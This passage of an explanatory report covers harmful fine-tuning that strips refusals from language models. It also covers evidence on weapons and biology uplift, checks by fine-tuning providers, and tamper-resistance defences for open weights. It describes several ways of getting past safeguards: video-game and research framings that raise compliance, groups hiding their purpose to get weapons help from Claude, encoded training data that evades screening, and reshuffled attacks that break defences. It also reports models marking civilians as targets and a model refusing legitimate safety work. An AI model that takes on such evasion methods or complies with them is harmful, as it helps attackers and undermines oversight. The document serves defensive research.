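Harmful fine-tuning mainly made this model less likely to refuse. Even a well-funded team using the developer's own training software could not make it much more capable.

### Novices in a laboratory

These biology tests consisted only of on-screen questions, but making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people acquire that skill. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

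The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The models ran without the separate safety filters that companies normally add, which makes the trial more relevant to open models than a test of ordinary chatbots would be.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference is far from statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a quarter as often as the others to 2.6 times as often.

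Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. AI users got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after finding the main results too sparse, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

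The participants' conversations show one reason the benefit was small. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got the specific genetic sequences and materials wrong. Removing refusals would not correct these mistakes, because the models were already answering the questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial measured the value of AI help as a whole, since it did not compare models with and without safeguards. A novice can gain at most that much from fine-tuning away a model's refusals. For someone working alone with a model from mid-2025, the gain would probably have been modest. The result is weaker evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, and it is no evidence about work that can be done entirely on a computer.

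### Stronger open models since 2025

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than twenty times as many as gpt-oss-120b. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, cites a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a cyber attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop the means of attack. In OpenAI's network exercises a year earlier, no model had succeeded without hints. Although the tests differ, open models have clearly become better at hacking.

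OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b added little to the danger from open models still holds, and newer releases have made its contribution even smaller. But OpenAI's conclusion that a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b fell below High does not apply to K3. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if every developer compares its new model only with the latest open rival, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Someone would have to repeat their experiment on each much stronger model. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, no major developer of open models has publicly shown whether its newest large models resist the removal of their safeguards.

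Developers are also less sure than they were that their models are too weak to help with dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models clearly could not give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it cannot offer the same assurance about its current ones. Anthropic relies partly on filters outside the model. When a researcher spent weeks planning work on a dangerous form of bird flu, these filters blocked the riskiest requests to stronger models. The researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. Such filters cannot protect open weights, so once open models become as capable as today's best closed ones, removing their refusals could matter much more than it did in 2025.

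Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, has tried to measure how useful models' answers already are. It sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. A reply counted as useful only if it went beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar time. About a third of the replies met that standard. Two of the models had lost their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

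Those last two figures measure only willingness, but the organisation judged that nine of the 27 models gave at least one set of accurate, practical instructions in the most dangerous categories. Attackers can also sometimes get help without fine-tuning. In the pilot, the compliance rate rose from 17% to 42% when the researchers kept the technical content of a request the same but gave its purpose as research instead of causing harm.

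### Software for a simulated attack drone

Conventional weapons have received much less study than biology and hacking. They suit language models better in one respect, because part of a modern weapon is software and models are good at programming. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test of whether models can write the code that steers a small drone into a vehicle.

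The test took place entirely in simulation. Each launch began with the drone in the air, a few hundred metres from a vehicle on a road. The software received the vehicle's position in the first camera image, then had to follow the vehicle and fly into it unaided. A model had twelve launches in each trial. After each launch, it received the results and could revise its code. The strike rate counts all twelve launches, so a model scored well only if it found a good solution early.

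Anthropic varied the vehicle's movement, colour and surroundings to make nine settings, and ran five trials of each, for a total of 60 launches per setting and 540 per model.

| Model | Parked, easily seen vehicle | Easily seen vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
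| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

K3 hit the parked vehicle in nine of 60 launches (15%). Its overall hit rate of 1.6% also amounts to about nine hits, so nearly all its successes came against the parked vehicle. No model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Even Opus 5 hit only 8% of the time when the vehicle was a dull colour.

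In two other tests, K3's results depended heavily on the conditions. It dropped a simulated load within five metres of a stationary target in 83% of flights. It navigated well in normal conditions, but ended up more than a hundred metres from its destination whenever the simulation interfered with satellite navigation.

The open model, K3, came closer to the best closed models at locating people. When models guessed where anonymous users lived from a week of their posts, K3's median error was 26.4 kilometres and Mythos Preview's was 20.1. The gap was far wider with photographs, at 385 kilometres for K3 and 37 for Mythos Preview. These tests resemble police or intelligence work in cities more than finding a moving unit on a battlefield.

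A strike rate in simulation cannot be treated as a real-world strike rate. The simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape, which made the task easier in some ways but also made camouflage more effective. Real drones can carry better cameras, and some have a separate device that tracks the target. The models also worked without the internet, ready-made code or a human partner. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a minimum estimate of what a motivated person could achieve with the same models. It did not measure how much a model would help a real group, which would still need materials and equipment.

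Anthropic sells closed models and argues in the same publication for limiting China's access to advanced chips, so it benefits if readers worry about Chinese open models. But the comparison is not especially flattering to Anthropic, since its own models were the most capable of helping to build a weapon.

An attacker who removed K3's refusals would probably keep most of the model's ability, as EdgeRunner AI did when it abliterated its own model. But the attacker would still have a model that misses a parked car in 85% of launches. For this task, K3's weak engineering limits it more than its refusals do.

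Fine-tuning on guidance problems might raise the strike rate, but Anthropic did not test that. OpenAI tried to improve hacking the same way and failed, which suggests that it could be difficult and that waiting for the next open model would be simpler.

### Weapons programmes that used Claude

Anthropic's threat report, published the same day, provides evidence of real use. It covers six cases related to conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four groups used Claude to write weapons software or design documents, and the other two used it for procurement or to gather intelligence on foreign weapons.

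The group in northern Yemen worked on guided rockets and longer-range missiles, using several copies of Claude to do the work of human software engineers. It test-fired one guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. In Russia, a small freelance team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones intended to choose and strike targets without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

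One Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its standard scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

In the four development cases, Anthropic found that the people involved already had the hardware and the expertise, and used Claude to speed up the programming and paperwork. The laboratory trial measured a different kind of help. A person who already has a rocket can test a model's code, notice mistakes and ask for corrections, so even an unreliable model may save time.

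All of them got this help from a closed model that still had its safety training. The safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and got others through. With a model that didn't refuse, it would not have needed to hide its purpose, and if that model were also open, Anthropic would have had no account to close. But the open models that Anthropic tested are worse at the work. Even so, some groups had begun to rely less on Claude. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that run without it, and the Chinese air-defence project connected its software to a model running on its own network.

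Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it cannot see how people use other companies' models, so the cases do not show how common such work is. No outside investigator appears to have confirmed the details. Anthropic banned the accounts and has since added filters for requests about weapons development.

### Targets that models mark without fine-tuning

Writing guidance software is difficult, but a weapons system also involves simpler tasks, such as picking out people and vehicles in an image. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested whether unmodified commercial models would do this. It built a fictional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, saved nearly 200 views of it as if from a drone, and asked the models to mark military targets in them.

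Most of the models marked targets when simply asked. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its replies, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78%, Claude Fable 5.2 in 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%. GPT-6 Astra did so in only 6%, but this rose to 92% when the researchers described the battlefield as part of a video game, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. The same framing raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's share from 36% to 82%. No filter outside the models blocked any request.

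The researchers also tested whether models would stop after seeing the results. In one task, a model reported whether people were visible at a location, a simulated strike followed, and the model then saw an image of the casualties. Most models continued the task. Models usually refused to decide on a strike themselves, so some safety training for this kind of work does exist, but it does not cover the steps before that decision.

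How much fine-tuning can increase compliance depends on how often a model already complies. If a model already marks targets in 78% of replies, removing all its refusals would make it at most 1.28 times as compliant (100 divided by 78). By contrast, gpt-oss-120b refused nearly all questions about creating biological threats before the same training and answered them afterward.

Refusals for this task also vary between versions of the same product. In a separate test with satellite images, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of replies, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. Developers can evidently make models more or less reluctant to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were preparing further safeguards, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In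 Tests*. If developers of open models also add more safety training for this task, fine-tuning will become a way to remove it.

Vals AI tested whether models would cooperate, not whether they would make good weapons. It did not specifically measure the targeting's accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. It also did not try the models in a real weapons system or test the versions that companies may supply to armed forces.

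The errors it did record were serious. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. The satellite images showed a school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, where a US strike had killed more than 150 people in February 2026, most of them children. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, although a wall had separated it from the compound for years. OpenAI's models never marked it. The test does not show that any of these models played a part in the strike.

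A model that makes such mistakes is not a usable weapon for an army that wants to obey the law, and fine-tuning it to refuse less would make the problem worse. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Anthropic said today's systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A group that does not care whom it kills has less reason to reject such a model.

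A large commercial model is also hard to use for controlling a drone, because it replies too slowly and is too big to run on the drone's own computer. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals sees a more immediate use for general models in labelling large amounts of combat footage, which could then be used to train specialised targeting systems. The Russian drone team had already trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine. A small model of that kind has no refusals to remove, and its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the labels it is trained on.

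## Can a company that sells fine-tuning stop harmful training?

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers can stop a lot of harmful training, but no published combination of checks stops all of it. Every check also blocks some honest customers, which limits how strict the company can be.

A quarrying firm might send a fine-tuning service a few thousand questions and answers about explosives to train a model that answers its engineers' questions. Someone planning a bombing could send a similar file under a similar company name. The provider can try to tell the two customers apart, or limit the damage, at every stage from opening the account to the model's daily use.

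### Who can train which models

OpenAI would turn both of them away, because it is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. The published timeline gives no reason for the closure, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI thought the service unsafe.

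Other companies still sell fine-tuning. The table gives examples of what customers could train in 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and the documentation of Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

| Company | Closed models | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 in three sizes | None |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini; GPT-5 in a private preview | gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B |
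| Amazon | Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.2 3B |
| Google | Gemini models | Llama 3.1 |

Many of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are old. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's smallest model when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that any customer could fine-tune it. An attacker who got past every check on one of these would have a less capable model than the best that those companies sell without fine-tuning.

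Cloud companies are offering more open models for fine-tuning. In March 2026, AWS added gpt-oss-120b and eleven others to its reinforcement fine-tuning service (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*). Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a similar service. Checks on these services matter less, because a customer whose job fails a check can download the same weights and train them elsewhere.

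Providers learn little about a customer's intentions from their limits on access. Microsoft lets only people with a particular role release a trained model, but the customer assigns that role to its own staff. This protects the quarrying firm from a careless employee but doesn't show Microsoft whether the firm is real. Google seems to restrict at least one newer model. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer called Dev_Team1 asked for permission to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and described an ordinary commercial use. A provider could ask for proof of identity and of a lawful business, which would make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name but would do less to stop an attacker who works for a real quarry.

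### Screening the training data

Providers can check a customer's examples before training begins. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If the material exceeds a set severity level, which customers cannot change, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. The description covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, so the details may differ for newer models.

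Strict screening annoys people with ordinary data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean training files as unsafe without explaining why. Another objected that a carefully prepared data set could pass and then fail a month later. Outsiders cannot verify that the files were harmless, but the complaints show how a false alarm affects customers. The quarrying firm would be especially likely to trigger one.

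Harmful training is harder to stop when each example in the data set is harmless on its own. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight such attacks from earlier research, and basic content moderation of the data caught none of them. A filter that checks examples one at a time misses these attacks because the harm comes from what the model learns from the examples together.

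*DataShield* (2026) proposes measuring each training example's effect on the model, whatever the example's content. It identifies a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to compliance, then calculates how far each example would push the model along it. A provider could remove the examples that push furthest before training starts. The method is meant for honest customers whose data weaken the safeguards by accident, and success there would not show that it would stop someone who designs data to evade it.

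*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues that filtering alone is not enough. Repairing the model afterwards is also difficult, because the provider may not know which examples did the damage or whether the customer will train the same model again. The paper suggests making the model more resistant to harmful training before customers submit any data. This requires no access to the data and no change to the service, so it suits a provider with privacy obligations.

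Training by reward is even harder to screen. Google's customers can supply a few dozen requests and up to 16 scoring rules, including rules written in their own code, and the model produces the answers itself. The file of requests may include reference answers for the scoring, but screening it cannot show everything the training will reward. Microsoft's researchers were able to undo safety training with a single request because the harm came from the scoring, so a provider has to examine the scoring rules and the answers they favour as well as the data.

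### Limiting what training can change

The provider also runs the training, and can change the algorithm so that the model learns the customer's task but keeps its refusals. Microsoft trains only adapters, which it presents as a way to save time and money. This is not enough to protect the refusals, because Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama 2's by training only adapters.

**Mixing in safety examples.** The simplest method adds harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the customer's data, so that each round of training also teaches the model to refuse. Its effect can be modest. In Qi and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it undid less than half of the loss of safety caused by training on harmless data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) notes that one method of this kind needs large, carefully prepared data sets and a lot of computing.

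In 2024, Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues found a version that needs fewer safety examples. The provider puts a secret phrase in front of each safety example, and later adds the same phrase to every request to the finished model. The model learns to associate the phrase with declining harmful requests. With as few as 11 such examples, models trained on harmful data were about as safe as the originals. The method works only if the provider controls every request, so it cannot protect a model that customers run themselves.

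**Protecting the opening words.** Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so Qi and colleagues designed a training method in 2024 that resists changes there. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every token in the customer's answers. Their method instead minimises the average, over the customer's examples, of

*L* = −Σ (2/*β*ₜ) ln *σ*(*β*ₜ ln[*p*ₜ / *q*ₜ]),

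where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the model in training gives to token *t* of the customer's answer, *q*ₜ is the probability that the original model gave it, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The number *β*ₜ sets how strongly the method resists change at that position.

The method multiplies ordinary training's correction for each token by 2/(1 + *r*^*β*), where *r* = *p*ₜ/*q*ₜ. At the start *r* is 1, so the factor is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once training has made a token ten times as probable as it was, the factor with *β* = 2 is 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, and the correction almost disappears. With *β* = 0.1, the factor is still 0.89. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which leaves most of the answer free to change.

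This method kept Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 4.6% after harmful training, and the model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well. It helps less against emergent misalignment, where the model gives bad advice in response to innocent questions that it would not have refused anyway.

**Correcting the changes to the weights.** Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, lets the customer's training finish and then adjusts the adapter. The provider subtracts the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model. For each layer, the difference *V* records how safety training moved the weights. If Δ*W* is the change that the customer's training made to the same layer, the provider computes

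Δ*W*′ = *VV*ᵀΔ*W* / ‖*V*‖,

where ‖*V*‖ is the overall size of *V*. This projection keeps mainly the part of the change that lies along the directions safety training used. If Δ*W* and Δ*W*′ point in similar directions, the provider leaves the layer alone. Otherwise it replaces Δ*W* with Δ*W*′. The threshold is a compromise, because correcting more layers protects more of the refusals but discards more of what the customer paid for.

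Hsu and colleagues reported that after training on purely harmful data, a model corrected in this way was about as safe as the original. When the data mixed harmful and harmless examples, the correction reduced the harm and the model still did well at its new task. The method needs no safety examples or further training. Its success is a little surprising, because a projection keeps as much of a change as it would of the exact reverse, so the mathematics alone does not guarantee that safety training survives.

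Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for safety did little to protect the model, apparently because training could undo its safety by changing other weights. Safe LoRA may work better because it checks the whole change to a layer after training, so it doesn't depend on freezing particular weights.

The main tests of all three methods used models that are now old, and an attacker who knew which method a provider used might prepare data to evade it. The checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe include none of the three methods.

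### Testing the finished model

Once training ends, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories and blocks its release if too many answers fail in any category. The categories include violence, threats, hate and instructions for illegal acts. A bomb-making answer should fail, but no category mentions weapons development or military targeting. A model fine-tuned to mark vehicles in drone images might pass all 13, because its answers would be coordinates. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm as in its data check. It also runs its safety tests if a customer pauses a job to use a half-trained copy.

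A pass mark is reliable only if the test gives much the same result each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 copies of fine-tuned models to see how much results depend on chance and on details of training that should not matter. The inconsistency its title refers to is a problem for a provider that makes a single decision to release or block a model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model had failed even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, so the cause was probably a fault in the service.

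Attacks in published tests have also passed providers' screening. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 reward for reporting the weakness, and Anthropic acknowledged it.

A fixed set of questions is a poor test because some harmful models misbehave only in conditions that the attacker knows. Egler and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate instead. They gave it the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to score the danger from 0 to 10. It could read individual examples or request a summary of the whole file, question both models and compare their replies, and write small programs. It could also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests and reword them to match anything suspicious in the data. In some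 cases it worked out from the examples that the fine-tuned model had learned a code, then asked a harmful question in that code and decoded the answer.

The researchers chose Sonnet because the deployed version of Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, refused to engage with some of the material. Protections that Anthropic had added caused these refusals, so such protections can evidently also hinder safety work.

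The auditor judged 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight malicious and five harmless, 20 times each. With all its tools, it gave a score of 9 or 10 in 56.2% of the audits of malicious models and in 1% of the audits of harmless ones. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once. The standard 330 requests alone, the closest thing in the study to a provider's usual test, caught 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate. Reading the training data alone caught 23.1%.

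The 1% figure comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The audits also covered only five models, and real customers are far more varied. Some false alarms were partly right, because harmless training had slightly weakened the model's refusals and the auditor detected it. The quarrying firm might well receive a high score for this reason.

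In another version, a second auditor read the conclusions of ten separate audits, checked their records and could investigate further. With access only to the data and the two models, it caught 49.4% of the malicious jobs without any false alarms, whereas a single auditor with the same tools caught 5.6%. Combining audits this way takes at least ten times as much work for each job, and the researchers already name cost as an obstacle to using even one auditor.

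### How many flagged jobs would be malicious

Because most customers are honest, even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious (providers do not publish the real figure). Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 would be malicious and 99,900 honest. The auditor would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 of the honest ones.

Only 56 of the 1,055 flagged jobs, or 5.3%, would be malicious. About 18 of every 19 customers under suspicion would have done nothing wrong, and 44 malicious jobs would have gone through unnoticed. In general, if a share *p* of jobs is malicious, and the auditor flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the honest ones, then the malicious share of flagged jobs is

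*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The result depends heavily on *f*, the false-alarm rate. If *f* were actually 5%, only about 1% of flagged jobs would be malicious, while if it were 0.1%, 36% would be. The share would also be 36% if *f* stayed at 1% but one job in 100 was malicious, which might be closer to the truth for customers the provider already had reason to suspect.

A provider could audit each job twice and act only when both audits raise a flag. If the audits made their mistakes independently, 76% of the jobs flagged by both would be malicious, but the provider would catch only 32% of the attacks. In practice, the mistakes would not really be independent. For example, a file full of questions about blasting would trigger the second audit for the same reason as the first.

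It is therefore better to have a person review flagged jobs than to close accounts automatically. A large company could review 1,055 jobs out of 100,000. An attacker can also try again, and with a 44% chance of escaping notice each time, would not need many attempts. Checking customers' identities would help with this, because a provider that confirms one attack can then refuse the same person's next job.

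Attackers will adapt too. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed. They conclude that attackers could still often evade the auditor and that it is not ready for commercial use.

### Watching the model in use

A provider that misses an attack during training can still catch the customer when they use the model, because every request and reply passes through its computers. Microsoft does not let customers download models that they fine-tune on its serverless service. This may be the first point at which the provider can tell the quarrying firm from the bomber, because the firm's engineers ask about rock and drill holes and the bomber must eventually ask about something else.

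A filter protects other people from a malicious customer only if the customer cannot change it. Google Cloud gives customers safety scores and lets them choose the thresholds that suit their business. This helps an honest firm keep harmful text from its own users, but a malicious customer would choose a lenient threshold.

Even then, a filter has to detect the harm. Some of Egler and colleagues' test models gave encoded answers, which an ordinary filter might let through because they look like nonsense or innocent prose. The weapons developers whom Anthropic found using Claude hid their purpose and got some requests through without any fine-tuning.

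Monitoring would also let the provider release the models it is unsure about from the 1,055 flagged jobs and watch their traffic more closely for a few weeks. Honest customers would get the models they paid for, but the provider would have to read a good deal of their confidential work, and some firms choose a fine-tuning service because it promises that nobody will read it.

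## Can open weights be made to resist harmful training?

Developers can make open weights harder to retrain for harmful use, but none of the best-known methods has held up against a varied set of attacks. Some defences that did well in their designers' own tests did much worse when other researchers changed the attack slightly or ran it again.

A company that sells fine-tuning can read the customer's data, control the training and monitor the finished model in use. It loses all these protections when it publishes the weights, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a developer can't control access to a file that anyone can download, or filter requests to a model on someone else's computer.

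The developer also has to choose a defence before seeing the attack, and can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. If an attacker's first attempt fails or ruins the model, they can start again from the original file in private. Only one attacker has to succeed, because that person can publish the modified weights for everyone else.

### Simulating attacks during training

Developers can prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating it during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training it to refuse. Then, in each round of training, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same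 attack would do less damage.

Let *θ* be the weights that the developer will release and *A*(*θ*) the weights after a simulated attack *A*. TAR looks for the *θ* that minimises

*λ*₁ E[*S*(*A*(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ *R*(*θ*),

where E is the average over the simulated attacks. *S* measures how unsafe the model is after an attack. *R* measures how much ordinary ability the unattacked model has lost, using its errors on harmless text and the change in its activations. The numbers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the two aims. Without *R*, the developer could get a perfect score by replacing the weights with random numbers.

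The choice of *S* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues designed one version of TAR to keep a model from regaining knowledge useful for weapons. They first rewarded large errors on dangerous text after the attack, but the model only learned to make the attacker's errors rise sharply in the first few steps (adjustments of the weights), after which the attack quickly recovered. They then rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. With this measure, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point. A second version of TAR protects refusals, and its *S* is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

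Minimising the formula exactly would mean calculating how each change to the released weights affects every later step of the attack, which would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as adding a fixed change *δ* to the weights, so that *A*(*θ*) = *θ* + *δ*. They calculate which adjustment would make the attacked copy safer and apply the same adjustment to the original.

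TAR's developers tested it against as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks, including some that had broken earlier versions, and the revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of training steps. An earlier version, which independent researchers later examined, claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps in tests with 28 attacks. Both claims mainly concern dangerous knowledge, since the original results showed only a marginal benefit for refusals.

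### Turning harmful content into noise

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, RepNoise, which aims to remove the information an attacker would want to recover. When a model reads a harmful question and answer, each layer produces activations that later layers use to continue the text. RepNoise trains the model until those activations look like random noise, while trying to preserve its performance on other text.

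The central part of the objective is to make

Σ *d*(*Z*ₗ, *N*)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the layers. *Z*ₗ is the set of activations that harmful text produces at layer *l*, *N* is random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution, and *d* measures how different the two are. If the sum were zero, the later layers could not tell one harmful text from another. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject again, which is much more work than teaching it to stop refusing.

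Rosati and colleagues' main claim was that a Llama 2 model treated this way still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They also reported that attacks that changed the weights more at each step could defeat the method, and that its success depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines chance events in training such as the order of the examples. The defence survived three passes through the harmful data with one seed, but the same attack defeated it in one pass with another. The main results came from a single standard seed, not an average across seeds.

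### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, which Yuhui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. An attacker can still train the model to stop refusing, but it should then be too impaired to be much use.

This works through the gradients, which show how a model's errors respond to small changes in its weights. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and *g*ᵤ the gradient of the error on useful, harmless ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers moves the weights by −*ηg*ₕ, where *η* is the step size. For a small step, the error on harmless text changes by about

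−*η* ‖*g*ₕ‖ ‖*g*ᵤ‖ *c*,

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of a gradient and *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two. If *c* is positive, harmful training also improves the model's harmless answers. If *c* is negative, it makes them worse. For example, if both gradients have length 2, *c* is −0.5 and *η* is 0.01, each step adds 0.02 to the error on harmless text.

SEAM makes *c* negative by minimising

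*c* − ln *L*ₕ + *λL*ᵣ.

*L*ₕ is the model's error on harmful answers, so the second term rewards a high *L*ₕ. *L*ᵣ is its error on refusals, and keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. According to Kuo and colleagues, SEAM's designers found that refusals worked better than harmless text for this purpose, because refusals kept the model's representations of harmful requests more stable.

The SEAM paper claimed that any attempt to train the model for harm would degrade its general performance. The mathematics alone does not guarantee this, because the formula describes a small step away from the released weights, and *c* can change as the weights move. The formula also does not cover attacks that do not follow the harmful gradient.

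### Running the same attack again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) was the first thorough check of these claims, and it was independent of the methods' designers. It tested RepNoise and TAR on the protected weights that the designers had published. Most of the attacks were ones the designers had claimed their methods could withstand, so a failure would count directly against those claims.

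Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with the original code, data, settings and scoring, and reproduced the published result. They then shuffled the harmful examples, changing nothing else, and ran the attack five times. The results varied widely. At two of the three step sizes in the original paper, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama 2 without RepNoise. They found the same problem with TAR when they repeated three of its original attacks with five seeds each.

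One likely reason is that the order of the examples changes the route the weights take during training. A defence may block the routes its designers tried and leave others open. For the attacker, a new order costs only another run. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a defence holds in 80% of training runs, an attacker who tries five times has about a 67% chance of breaking it at least once. Averaging over several runs makes such a defence look good, but attackers will keep only their most successful run.

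Other small changes also altered the results, including a different program for the same fine-tuning, slightly different training settings and a new format for the test questions. The question format is especially important when testing methods meant to remove knowledge, because a model that fails a question in one format may still have the knowledge and answer correctly in another. Qi and colleagues found that supposedly removed information was often easy to recover.

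They also warned against reading too much into their results, since they examined only two defences, which later versions might improve. A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still hinder less determined ones. They drew a stronger conclusion about testing, because even careful designers had overestimated how durable their safeguards were.

A later comparison shows that one seed can reverse the ranking of two defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports tests of RepNoise and a newer defence, BECON, under two attacks, with three seeds each. A lower score means a less harmful model.

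| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More passes through the data | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| More passes through the data | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
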